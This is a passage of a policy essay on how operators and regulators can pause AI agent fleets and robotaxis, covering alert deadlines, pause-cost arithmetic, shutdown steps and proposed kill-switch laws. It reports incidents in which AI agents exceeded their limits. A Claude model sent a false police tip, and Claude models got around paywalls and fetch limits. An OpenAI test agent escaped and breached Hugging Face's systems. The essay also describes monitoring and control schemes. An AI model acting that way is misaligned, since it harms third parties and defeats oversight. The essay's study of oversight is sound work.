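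For AI agents, much of the evidence comes from automated monitors that read the agents' activity and flag anything suspicious. These monitors raise too many false alarms for an operator to suspend the fleet each time. Suppose a fleet has 1,000 agents that each act every two seconds, for a total of 900,000 actions in 30 minutes. A monitor that wrongly flags one action in 10,000 would raise 90 false alarms in that time. The operator therefore needs a second check to pick out the serious alerts, and a limit on how long that check may take.

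### OpenAI's alert and pause rule

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on August 18, 2026, describes such a rule. It followed an incident in which OpenAI's agents acted outside their permitted limits for days.

The monitoring starts with simple detectors that inspect a model's internal activity as it produces each token (a word or part of a word). They pass possible problems to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the agent's actions, any available reasoning and the whole sequence of events. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of this system flagging concerning activity.

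If the system detects a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can "conclusively determine" within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

OpenAI's rule requires staff to pause the system when they can't tell whether a fault is real. Normally they would let it run while they kept looking. The difference matters because people rarely have conclusive evidence in the first hour of an incident.

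The rule still depends on somebody responding to the alert. SecurityWeek describes the pause as required, but OpenAI says it expects staff to pause the activity, and it doesn't describe an automatic pause if nobody responds. An operator could add a timer that pauses the activity after 30 minutes unless an employee cancels the timer and gives a reason.

OpenAI also doesn't explain what happens if the three teams disagree. Researchers who have waited weeks for a training run have more reason than the security team to call an alert a false alarm. The simplest solution would be to let any one team order the pause without an executive's approval.

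The rule covers OpenAI's internal work, not the agents its customers run. Monitoring is mandatory for training and evaluations that involve tools when the model is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For Astra, which OpenAI had not yet released, it is mandatory for all use with tools. A pause may therefore stop only one training run, but an operator could apply the same deadlines and default to a whole fleet.

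### Stopping first and reviewing afterwards

An agent that acts every two seconds can take 900 actions while staff spend their 30 minutes checking an alert. If the alert also took 30 minutes to arrive, the total is 1,800 actions, plus any it took before the monitoring detected a problem. A robotaxi might complete two or three trips in the same hour.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a faster procedure that the company uses for some of its tests. A classifier, a program that sorts activity into categories, looks for a model aggressively probing its test environment, trying to escape it or unexpectedly gaining internet access. The classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. The agent has already stopped when the person reviews the case, so a slow review causes delay but gives the agent no further chance to act.

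Automatic stopping works well for a single test because ending one by mistake does little harm. Suspending 10,000 agents that serve customers does much more, so a short human check makes more sense. An operator can combine the two by stopping the flagged agent immediately and using the 30 minutes to decide about the others. It could also suspend the fleet automatically if, for example, the classifier stopped five agents for the same reason within ten minutes.

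OpenAI also offers its business customers a form of automatic stop. According to its *Misalignment monitoring*, the system reviews an agent's reasoning and actions and can stop a conversation when it finds a potential problem. But the review runs separately from the agent's work, so a harmful action may finish before the system flags it.

The automatic stop also covers only some agents. It works when a request preserves the conversation in a way that lets the system recognize its continuation. For other requests through the same interface, the system can send an alert but does not stop the conversation. It does not monitor requests through Chat Completions, another OpenAI interface. A customer with agents on both interfaces could see those on the first one stop and wrongly assume that the system had checked the others and found nothing wrong.

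### The false tip to Philadelphia police

These deadlines help only if somebody notices the problem. At 11:27 p.m. on July 18, 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) explains that the model's assignment was to make up example tasks and perform them on randomly selected web pages. The model wrote that it remembered seeing someone who matched the description near the street named on the page.

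Anthropic discovered on September 28 that its model had sent a false tip about an unsolved Philadelphia murder 72 days earlier, and told the police on October 7, according to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026). The police, who had not known about the tip, called the two-month delay "unacceptable". Anthropic's instructions had prohibited the model from logging in, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but not from sending forms.

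The tip did little damage because it went to spam and never reached homicide investigators. Officials didn't explain why it went there, so this may have been luck. A detective who received it might have spent days looking for a witness who didn't exist.

Anthropic found this and other problems in a review of its models' activity that began in July. In some cases, Claude had worked around a restriction to reach data that required a fee or an access token. In others, it had used link-shortening services to get past limits on its web-fetching tool. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the real-world impact of the cases found so far as minimal.

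*Anthropic не може надійно контролювати своїх агентів на базі штучного інтелекту* (Сизов, 2026) reports that Anthropic has switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it is confident that it can monitor and control its agents. The known harm was small, but Anthropic had learned that its models could act on real websites for months without the company noticing. The case for suspending a robotaxi fleet that has lost contact with its operator is similar.

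This partial stop was broader than the company's earlier response. After three more serious incidents that it disclosed in July, Anthropic had paused outside cybersecurity evaluations of its unreleased models and, briefly, its own tests of them, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

### When a pause is worth its cost

Staff who receive an ambiguous alert need to know roughly how sure they should be before they suspend a fleet. They can work this out in advance by comparing the harm a pause would cause with the harm a real fault would cause.

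Suppose a pause costs $40,000 an hour in lost business, and a real fault causes $2 million of harm an hour while the fleet keeps running. If p is the probability that the fault is real, pausing pays when:

p × $2,000,000 > $40,000

So pausing pays once p exceeds 2%. This is far below the level at which most people would say that something was probably wrong.

A company that pauses at this threshold has to accept many false alarms. Out of 50 alerts that each have a 2% chance of being real, about 49 will be false. Fifty one-hour pauses cost $2 million, the same as one hour of the real fault. Managers who judge each pause by whether it turned out to be necessary would conclude that their staff were wrong 98% of the time, and might discourage them from pausing again. Managers should judge each pause by what the staff knew at the time.

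The 2% threshold applies only if a pause prevents all the harm. If half the harm would continue because the agents have left jobs running elsewhere, the threshold doubles to 4%. A pause that also disrupts essential work costs more, and the threshold rises in proportion. At $200,000 an hour, the threshold would be 10%.

Restarting the fleet may add a fixed cost, which can justify a brief check before pausing. Suppose an alert has a 10% chance of being real and a restart costs $50,000. A company that pauses immediately has a 90% chance of paying for an unnecessary restart, an expected waste of $45,000. Keeping the fleet running while staff investigate risks an average of $200,000 of harm an hour but saves the $40,000 an hour that a pause would cost. The net cost of waiting is $160,000 an hour, which reaches $45,000 after about 17 minutes.

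With these figures, staff should check whether an alert is real before pausing the fleet if checking takes five minutes, but should pause first if it takes half an hour. OpenAI's 30 minutes would be too long here, though it could be reasonable if most of its alerts are much less likely to be real or if restarting costs far more.

### Why an operator may wait too long

The calculation above includes all the harm, whoever suffers it. An operator that counts only the harm to itself will get a different answer. In Philadelphia, for example, the police would have suffered most of the harm if detectives had followed the false tip.

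Suppose again that a pause costs the operator $40,000 an hour and a real fault does $2 million of harm an hour, but the operator pays for only part of that harm.

| Share of the harm the operator pays | Operator's cost per hour of a real fault | Chance of a real fault above which the operator gains by pausing |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $2,000,000 | 2% |
| 50% | $1,000,000 | 4% |
| 10% | $200,000 | 20% |
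| 2% | $40,000 | None, even if the fault is certain |

Suppose an operator pays 10% of the harm its fleet causes and receives an alert with a 10% chance of being real. Continuing for another hour would cause an expected $200,000 of harm, of which the operator expects to pay $20,000. Pausing would cost it $40,000, so it continues, even though pausing would cost everyone combined a fifth as much.

An operator may also pause too readily if it ignores the losses a pause causes customers, such as passengers who can't get home. If customers lose $60,000 an hour on top of the operator's $40,000, the right threshold is 5%. That is still well below the 20% at which this operator would act, so with these figures waiting too long remains the bigger danger.

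Competition makes pausing harder. When OpenAI paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks in August 2026, it lost time that its rivals could use. Days earlier, Anthropic had argued that its safeguards were strong enough that it didn't need to slow down, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. OpenAI was also preparing to go public and had said it would pay for the extra monitoring itself. The monitoring takes roughly 20% of the computing power used to run the monitored models. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, an AI safety group, said the effort looked genuine but that market pressure would partly determine how long it lasted.

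The decision to pause is still evidence that a company will sometimes voluntarily accept a large cost. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reported that this was the first time OpenAI had paused parts of AI development over safety concerns. But the company made the decision after a public incident, when carrying on as before could have damaged its reputation. Experts told Forlini's magazine, Fortune, that the computing needed to investigate the incident probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. An operator with an ambiguous alert that no outsider knows about has less reason to pause, because customers would notice a pause immediately, while the fault may turn out to be harmless or never be discovered.

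A company can reduce this bias by choosing the threshold before an incident, when no particular deadline or customer is at stake. It can also give the decision to staff whose pay and promotion don't depend on keeping the fleet running. Making the company pay for more of the harm, through fines or lawsuits, would address the cause of the bias, but only for harm that somebody detects and traces to the company.

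### Freezing in the lane or parking first

Whoever suspends the fleet also has to decide where the units should stop. The quickest method is to make every robotaxi brake where it is, but this can leave cars in the middle of fast roads, as happened in Wuhan.

During the planned part of its blackout suspension, Waymo ordered its cars to pull over and park, then returned them to their depots "in waves". Waymo told Smart Cities Dive (2025) that most of the trips under way finished before the cars parked or went back. The orders came too late to prevent the traffic jam.

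Returning in waves matters because a depot can admit only so many cars at once. If 400 cars arrive together at a depot whose gate admits five a minute, the last one will get in after 80 minutes, and most will have to wait in the street. Cars that are already parked can stay where they are until the depot has room.

Parking takes longer than braking, and the car has to drive itself to a space. That is acceptable when the problem is a shortage of remote staff or a power cut. If the driving software has started to ignore pedestrians, every extra minute of driving is dangerous, and a car blocking a lane may be the smaller risk. An operator therefore needs one command to park the cars and another to stop them immediately, and staff need to know which faults call for each.

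### The sequence for halting an agent fleet

An operator of AI agents has a similar choice between cutting them off immediately and letting them reach a good stopping point. It also has more to shut down, because an agent's work may be spread over several computers and accounts. A sensible order for most faults is:

1. **Refuse new work.** The operator stops accepting tasks and turns off any schedules that launch agents. This is cheap and easy to reverse, so staff can do it while they are still deciding about the rest.
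2. **Halt inference.** Inference is the process by which a model produces its output. Without it the agents receive no next steps.
3. **Revoke credentials.** This blocks programs that the agents wrote and left running, which may need a password or key but not a model. Staff need separate credentials for the cleanup, or they will lock themselves out too.
4. **Cancel queued jobs and subordinate agents.** A subordinate agent is one that another agent has started. Staff should make sure that the parent has stopped first, since it may treat the loss of a subordinate as an ordinary failure and start a replacement.
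5. **Save the state.** Staff preserve each agent's task record, files and list of actions, so they can find work that is half finished. They have to do this before anyone wipes the computers, and should start earlier if a shutdown would erase the records.
6. **Move critical work to a backup.** Another model, simpler software or people take over the tasks that can't wait.

Suppose a company has 2,000 agents that pay its bills, and a fault makes them send money to the wrong suppliers. At 2 p.m. the company halts inference, so the agents take no further steps. But they have already scheduled 300 payments for 3 p.m., and the bank has accepted them. Revoking the agents' key to the bank doesn't stop those payments, so an employee with a separate key has to cancel all 300 within the hour.

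One of the agents has also started 40 subordinate agents on a rented computer, where they use another company's model. Halting inference on the main model doesn't affect them. They keep working until staff revoke their keys or shut down the computer, which staff can't do unless they know the subordinates exist. The payroll department also has to pay that afternoon's wages by hand.

After its own incident, OpenAI began by halting inference in its research clusters for runs that could execute code or use tools with internet access. This let it stop the whole class without first deciding which runs were dangerous.

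When OpenAI's monitoring stops a customer's agent, OpenAI recommends that the customer send no further actions, not retry automatically, and preserve the records of requests and tool use. Automatic retries are a particular danger because many programs treat any refused request as a temporary error and resend it. OpenAI provides no general way to resume a stopped conversation, so a customer without the records may have to reconstruct the task.

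The backup needs as much planning as the shutdown. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that when Anthropic's classifiers flagged a prompt to Claude Fable 5 in the company's own apps, the software automatically switched to an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. A fleet-wide suspension would send the backup all the critical work at once, rather than individual prompts, so the operator would have to reserve enough capacity. Switching models also won't help if the fault lies in the agents' instructions or in a stolen key, and the replacement would use the same ones.

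The best order depends on the fault. If agents are copying private data to an outside server, staff should revoke their credentials first, because the damage grows for as long as the agents have access. If the agents are working correctly but a service they need is about to fail, staff can let each one finish its current step and save its work, much as Waymo let most passengers finish their trips.

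Staff are unlikely to work out these differences well during an emergency. A paper on robotaxi regulation that Matthew Wansley coauthored recommends requiring companies to take part in simulated emergencies, Smart Cities Dive reported. An agent operator could rehearse on a copy of its systems with fake payments and accounts, and include a few subordinate agents that staff have to find themselves.

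## Ordering an operator to stop its fleet

An operator that pays for only part of the harm its fleet causes may keep the fleet running when it should pause. A regulator can then order it to stop. But no US agency that oversees robotaxis has a switch that halts the cars, so the company's staff must carry out the order.

### Permit suspensions and recalls

The California DMV can suspend the permits that let a company run driverless cars on the state's public roads. The CPUC can separately suspend the company's permission to carry passengers. If only the CPUC acted, the cars could still drive around empty.

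NHTSA relies on recalls because it has no robotaxi permit to suspend. Companies don't need its approval to run cars that meet federal safety standards. A company that finds a safety defect has five working days to report it to NHTSA, and must then correct it. Most recalls begin with such a report, often after NHTSA has started asking questions. If the company denies that there is a defect, NHTSA can order a recall, but it first has to investigate, hear the company's side and prepare to defend its decision in court.

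| Action | What the company must do | What it can usually still do |
|---|---|---|
| DMV suspends the driverless permits | Take its driverless cars off California's public roads | Test with a human driver, and operate in other states |
| CPUC suspends the passenger permit | Stop carrying passengers in driverless cars | Drive the cars without passengers |
| Company recalls its software under NHTSA's oversight | Correct the defect | Keep the cars on the road in the meantime |

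### Cruise's suspension in 2023

On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, and then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. The DMV suspended Cruise's deployment and driverless testing permits on October 24, and the CPUC suspended its passenger permit.

The DMV's two main reasons were that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. The department said Cruise had at first shown it a video that ended before the dragging. Cruise insisted that it had shown the whole video. A law firm hired by Cruise later found that employees had tried to play all of it over a poor internet connection and had not pointed out the dragging.

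More than three weeks passed between the crash and the suspension, partly because the DMV depended on Cruise to explain what had happened. Two days after the suspension, Cruise voluntarily halted its driverless cars in the rest of the country, where California's suspension had no effect.

### Austin's request about school buses

In the fall of 2025, school bus cameras in Austin, Texas, repeatedly recorded Waymo cars driving past while children got on or off. The Austin Independent School District wrote to Waymo on November 20 that it had counted 19 violations since the start of the school year. Some happened after Waymo said it had updated its software. The district asked the company to stop operating from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it could guarantee that its cars would obey the law.

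Waymo declined. It said that an update on November 17 had made its cars better than human drivers at dealing with school buses.

The district had no power to order a stop. A 2017 Texas law bars local governments from regulating automated vehicles, and the state did not yet require robotaxi companies to hold an authorization that it could suspend. The district's police could issue tickets but could not use them to take a fleet off the road.

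NHTSA was already investigating, after a video showed a Waymo car passing a school bus in Atlanta. In December Waymo recalled the software on 3,067 cars. The cars already had the remedy, the November 17 update, so the recall took none of them out of service. The school district reported more violations in December and January, and on January 23 the National Transportation Safety Board opened its own investigation. The board studies accidents and recommends changes, but it can't order a company to make them.

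Waymo had a reasonable argument for refusing. If its cars crash less often than human drivers do, taking them off the road for more than eight hours a day would put some passengers in more dangerous cars. But the district was worried about one specific failure, which had continued after Waymo said it had dealt with it, and a better overall record did not protect children getting off buses from that failure. Waymo could also have offered a narrower restriction, such as keeping its cars off bus routes during those hours.

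The owners of the bus cameras had the best evidence, but they could only ask the operator to stop. A business whose systems record an AI agent misbehaving would be in much the same position.

### China's freeze on new licenses

In April 2026, after the Wuhan outage, China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and other agencies suspended new licenses for "level four" vehicles, Bloomberg reported. These cars need no human ready to take over, as long as they stay within set limits such as a mapped area. The agencies also halted robotaxi expansion and new test projects, and told local governments to strengthen their safety reviews.

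Baidu's cars in Wuhan were out of service, but S&P Global's *Mainland China halts new Level 4 robo-taxi licenses* describes the freeze as a nationwide pause on approvals, which would leave operators elsewhere free to keep running the cars they already had. The freeze also affected companies that had nothing to do with the outage, and shares in two of Baidu's competitors, Pony AI and WeRide, fell.

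This approach has some appeal when the cause of a failure is unknown, because it keeps additional cars from being exposed. But it doesn't make the existing cars safer. Another company's fleet could have stalled the next evening if it had the same weakness.

A regulator would find it hard to freeze an agent fleet this way, since companies can start thousands more agents without a license. It could more easily delay the release of a new model, while the agents already running continued on the old one.

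### The order that took two Anthropic models offline

The US government has already forced an AI company to withdraw models that customers were using, but it had to use export control laws, which were written to govern transfers of sensitive technology. On June 12, 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to obtain US approval before letting foreign nationals use Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) called this use of the laws unprecedented.

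The government had learned that Amazon researchers could get around Fable 5's safeguards. The model would then find security weaknesses in software and show how to exploit them, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026).

Anthropic said it could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. The Institute for Law & AI concluded that the government had, in practice, required the company to withdraw Fable 5 from the public. The department lifted the restrictions on June 30 and Anthropic restored access on July 1, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026).

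An order aimed at some users thus became a complete 19-day stop because Anthropic couldn't tell which users the order covered. An official who ordered a company to stop only the agents working on power grids could cause the same problem. The case also suggests that a company can quickly switch off a model on its own servers if it has to.

### Who the AI Kill Switch Act would cover

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), or H.R. 9917, is meant to replace such improvised orders with a dedicated power. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) would exercise that power through its Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the bill on July 23.

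A "covered technology" is an AI system whose developers used computing power worth more than $100 million at US cloud prices. A company becomes a "covered entity" if it meets three conditions:

- It operates such a system, or another system that incorporates one.
- It makes the technology available to others, for example through a hosted service.
- It and its affiliates earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year.

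Companies that offer the technology only for personal, academic or noncommercial use would be exempt. DHS would have to update both definitions within 90 days of enactment and every year after, so what the law covers could change.

These conditions cover large AI developers but leave out most companies that merely use their models. The online retailer whose 400 refund agents pay customers twice would fall outside the bill, because it doesn't sell access to AI. DHS could order the company serving the model to cut off the retailer's account. If the retailer ran a downloaded model on its own computers, DHS would have nobody to send the order to. The bill does tell the department to consider how developers make their models' weights available when it updates the definitions. (The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone with a copy can run it.)

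### What companies would have to be able to do

DHS would have to require each covered company to maintain the technical ability to do four things:

1. Stop inference, so the model produces no more output.
2. End users' access to the technology.
3. Suspend a particular account, user or "use pattern" that the company or DHS identifies as a risk.
4. Shut the technology down.

The ability to suspend one account or type of use would give officials a workable partial stop, which Commerce lacked in June. But the list omits revoking agents' credentials, canceling their scheduled jobs and finding subordinate agents. A company could stop inference and still have 300 mistaken payments waiting at a bank. DHS might read "shut down" broadly enough to include this cleanup, since the bill defines an AI system to include software and tools that use AI to operate autonomously, but listing those steps would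 be safer.

DHS would also have to consider requiring graduated measures for use when there is evidence of a "credible risk" of an incident. A company might slow the model down, limit users' access, reduce the model's computing power or disable one capability before suspending it entirely. The company might also move work that depends on the model to a backup or an earlier version. DHS would have to consider the danger of disrupting critical infrastructure, such as a hospital or power company that relied on the model.

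DHS must issue its binding rules within 90 days but has 180 days to publish voluntary standards for shutting systems down. Companies could therefore have to build the controls before seeing the department's advice on how to do it.

### What would trigger an order

DHS could issue an emergency order only after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. It would have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence but would not need court approval. The order would have to be proportionate to the incident.

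Four kinds of event count:

- Something sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut the system down.
- The system does something its developer or operator did not intend, causing at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage.
- The system hides a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- A loss of control occurs, meaning that the system pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend. Examples include changing its safety restrictions or gaining access to its own weights without permission.

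Only the second requires any harm, so officials could act after an agent had disabled its monitoring but before it had hurt anyone. The bill's definition of a loss of control is so wide that, read literally, it could include a customer service agent that learned to end conversations quickly instead of solving problems. The proportionality requirement would have to stop officials from shutting down a whole company over such an agent.

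DHS could order a stop only after an incident had happened, even if it had good reason to expect one. Some supporters have described a broader power than the bill contains. In *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, 2026), Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, said the bill would let the government act when a deployed system "poses a credible risk of catastrophic harm". The bill uses "credible risk" for the measures that companies may have to be able to take, not for the emergency power.

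That would probably have ruled out an order in the Fable 5 case. Researchers had found a way around the model's safeguards, which is a warning of future misuse and doesn't clearly fit any of the four categories. Lieu's office still cites the case as one of two recent events whose problems the bill addresses.

The grounds for an emergency order also leave out a company hiding an incident from the government, although they include an AI model hiding its actions from a monitor. The company would face a fine for failing to report the incident, whereas the DMV could suspend Cruise's permits partly for what Cruise had failed to disclose.

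### Whether an incident during testing would count

Lieu's office also cites the July breach of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, using a GPT model together with an unreleased one. The agent escaped the test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Lieu and Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed its role.

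But the bill excludes events that occur during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means attacking or provoking a system to find its flaws. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) pointed out that the breach began during such a test, and that the bill covers systems offered to third parties, while the model involved was unreleased.

DHS could argue that the exclusion no longer applied once the agent had escaped, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing "in a controlled environment" and Hugging Face's servers were not part of OpenAI's controlled environment. A company could reply that the agent was still carrying out the task it was given in the test, and that "other structured testing" is undefined and so doesn't require a controlled environment. The company's argument seems to fit the bill's wording better, though the department's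 seems closer to its purpose. An official shouldn't have to wait for a court to settle this during an emergency.

Even if the breach counted as an incident, OpenAI might not be a covered entity with respect to the unreleased model, because it had no revenue from that model and hadn't made it available to anyone. DHS could have a better claim over the GPT model.

It makes sense to exclude tests, because developers need to provoke dangerous behavior to find it, and they might test less if every alarming result could bring a shutdown order. But this reasoning applies only to what happens inside the test environment, not to an agent that breaks into another company's computers.

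California's DMV can suspend a robotaxi operator's testing permit as well as its deployment permit, and it suspended both of Cruise's. A car being tested is as dangerous to pedestrians as a deployed one. The bill could likewise cover any test in which the system affects outsiders without their consent.

### Deadlines, appeals and penalties

A company that receives an order would have to preserve the model's weights and activity data, notify affected users where practicable, and confirm to DHS that it had carried out the order. It would have to do all this "as soon as practicable", and the bill sets no deadline for the stop itself. DHS could presumably set one in the order. By comparison, a robotaxi company in California has two minutes to instruct its fleet after receiving an emergency geofencing message.

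The reporting deadline may be a bigger problem. Companies would have 15 days after learning of an incident to tell DHS. An agent that acts every two seconds would take 648,000 actions in that time. Unless the department heard about the incident from another source, its power to issue an order would do little for the first two weeks. A much earlier initial report, even one stating only that something had gone wrong, would help more than a precise deadline for complying with an order.

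The order would stay in force during an appeal. The company would have 48 hours to ask DHS to reconsider, and the department would have five days to reply. If it didn't reply, the request would be denied. The company could also petition a federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order. A mistaken order could last about a week before the request was decided, and much longer if the company had to persuade a court. The DMV's process is slower, with a wait of up to 21 days for a hearing on an immediate restriction, but the company does get a hearing.

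Most violations would carry a penalty of up to $2 million a day. The maximum would be $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions, including by defying an order. Before imposing a penalty, DHS would have to give notice, offer a hearing, and consider the company's good faith and previous record. Companies would have 30 days to correct trivial violations and technical defects without penalty.

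A company that only just reaches the $500 million revenue threshold earns about $1.4 million a day from the technology, so the larger fine is almost 15 times its daily revenue. The fine would equal the daily revenue of a company that earned $7.3 billion a year:

$20 million × 365 = $7.3 billion

The largest AI companies take in more revenue than that. Revenue isn't profit, so the fine could still cost such a company more than it gained by refusing, but it might decide to pay. A lawsuit would probably be more effective. DHS could refer the case to the Attorney General, who could ask a federal court to order compliance, and executives who ignored the court could be punished for contempt.

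Even then, people at the company would have to carry out the order. DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) observes that the government would still depend on private, profit-driven companies to cooperate. The name "kill switch" is misleading here because the company would control the switch.

### The bill's progress in Congress

At the end of November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants Congress to pass it in the lame-duck session, before the new Congress starts in January. Otherwise the bill will expire and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Lieu will be in a stronger position by then, because House Democrats elected him caucus chair on November 18 and will control the new House.

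A competing proposal, the FRONTIER Act, would also let the government halt the deployment of dangerous models. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it in July. As introduced, it would have barred states from imposing certain new duties on AI developers. Lieu told Bloomberg Government that federal standards should be a minimum that states may exceed. Trahan later outlined a revision that takes a similar approach, but she had not released its text by late November.

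### Anthropic's draft bill

Politico published a different proposal on October 16, and Anthropic confirmed that it had been circulating the draft in Congress. The draft would have a judge decide whether to stop a model. The Commerce Department would petition the federal district court in Washington, and no other agency or official could suspend a model's development, deployment or internal use.

The department would have to show a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026).

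Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, adds that the court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or to outside evaluators. The court would have to consider the harm an order would cause to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, objects that the draft doesn't require the court to consider the harm of leaving the model running.

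The first suspension under the draft bill could last 45 days, according to *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* (Rijo, 2026). The 37-page draft was unfinished, with penalties and some time limits still in brackets or blank.

| | California DMV's immediate restriction | AI Kill Switch Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The department | Secretary of Homeland Security | A federal judge, at Commerce's request |
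| What they must find | An imminent hazard | A covered incident has occurred | An imminent catastrophic risk |
| Minimum harm | None | 10 deaths or $100 million, but none for loss of control | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion |
| Company's chance to object | Afterwards, at a hearing | Afterwards, to DHS or a court | In court |
| Length of the stop | Until the department is satisfied | No fixed limit | 45 days at first |

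Anthropic's draft would let a judge act before anything had gone wrong, which is an advantage over Lieu's bill. It also appears to cover models that a company uses only internally, and Hashim credits it with useful provisions on containment failures. The draft might therefore suit the Hugging Face breach better than the bill does, provided that Commerce could show the danger was large enough. That would have been difficult, because the breach was alarming mainly for what it suggested about future models, and no one reported damage anywhere near $1 billion.

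Outside evaluators would have to tell the Commerce Department about an imminent risk within 72 hours, while a company would have 15 days to file an incident report under Lieu's bill. But the department would still have to prepare a case for court.

Anthropic has promised changes. Anthony Cimino, who leads its federal affairs team, said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that states should keep an important role in regulating a developer's ability to shut down its models. Cimino also said it was probably time to reconsider the risk thresholds, which came from California law.

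### Shutdown powers in the UK

Members of the House of Lords have asked the British government for emergency powers to shut down dangerous AI systems, according to *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* (Kelly, 2026). The Russian security news site SecurityLab reported in September that the authorities could switch off an entire data center as a last resort.

If officials shut down a whole data center, they would not need to find the right agents, and they could in principle cut off the electricity without the AI company's help. But one data center may serve thousands of unrelated customers, including hospitals and banks. The company could also move the work to servers in another country, where British officials have no authority. The legal power to shut down a data center might be worth having as a last resort, but it would be a poor way to deal with one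 faulty fleet.

The government took a more limited step on October 19, when it put forward an amendment to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. The amendment is intended to help it understand AI security incidents and prevent them from recurring. Detailed regulations and a consultation with industry will follow, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. Elle Smith (2026) writes in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that the government would have broad discretion to inspect and test AI companies anywhere in the world. This could give officials better evidence for a shutdown order, but it wouldn't give them control of a foreign company's servers.

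### Fast orders and their risks

Supporters of letting officials act at once argue that some AI failures may be irreversible. Mowshowitz (2026), who writes a widely read AI newsletter, says in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that the government should take a dangerous model down first and argue about it later. Mowshowitz adds that the June order already worked this way, but its improvised form damaged relations with allies and trust in US technology, so a formal power that companies could quickly challenge in court would be better.

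Cimino replies that the power to halt a model is substantial and needs safeguards against abuse, so courts should apply a meaningful standard, but not one so strict that the power is never used. Cimino adds that a court could act quickly in an emergency, as it can for urgent workplace dangers. Mowshowitz points out that in those workplace cases a judge can issue a temporary order without first notifying the employer. The two positions are closer than they sound, because a court that could act within hours would meet much of the demand for speed.

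Anthropic has an interest in making such orders harder to issue, since it would be subject to them. It also has direct experience of what can go wrong. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* reports that the company was calling for a blocking power while fighting the Pentagon in court over being designated a supply chain risk. A company in that position can reasonably support the power while distrusting the officials who might use it.

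The June order illustrates the danger of error. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, said the weakness in Fable 5 might be narrow and cited the security executive Katie Moussouris, who said the information the model revealed was far more useful to defenders than to attackers. If that is right, the government cut off everyone for almost three weeks to guard against a small risk. Mowshowitz, in *The AI Ad-Hoc Prior Restraint Era Begins*, quotes a critic, apparently the Abundance Institute, calling such authority "ripe for abuse no matter the administration".

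Another objection is that a shutdown order from Washington would also disrupt companies in other countries that rely on American models. Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) reported that other governments were increasingly wary of this control. The day before Lieu and Moran introduced their bill, Reuters reported that Secretary of State Marco Rubio had asked US diplomats to push back on talk of a "kill switch" in American technology.

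How much a court's approval costs depends mainly on how long it takes. Suppose, as before, that a real fault does $2 million of harm an hour and a pause costs $40,000 an hour. If DHS stops the fleet by mistake and takes seven days to lift the order, the mistake costs:

168 hours × $40,000 = $6.72 million

If the fault is real and a court needs three days to approve a stop, the delay costs $2 million an hour in harm, less the $40,000 an hour that the pause would have cost:

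72 hours × $1.96 million = about $141 million

With these figures, an immediate order is the better choice if the chance of a real fault is above about 4.5%. If the court can decide in six hours, the delay costs only about $11.8 million, and acting without a judge makes sense only if the officials think the chance of a real fault is above about 36%.

The calculation assumes that officials are trying to reduce harm. It doesn't account for officials who use the power, or threaten to use it, to punish a company or extract a concession. Requiring a judge's approval protects against that much better than giving the company a right to ask the same department to reconsider.

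Congress could combine the two approaches by letting DHS order an immediate stop that expires after, say, three days unless a court extends it. In the example, this would reduce the cost of a mistaken order from $6.72 million to $2.88 million. The department would also know that it had to show a judge its evidence within days.

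## Checking that the fleet has stopped and letting it restart

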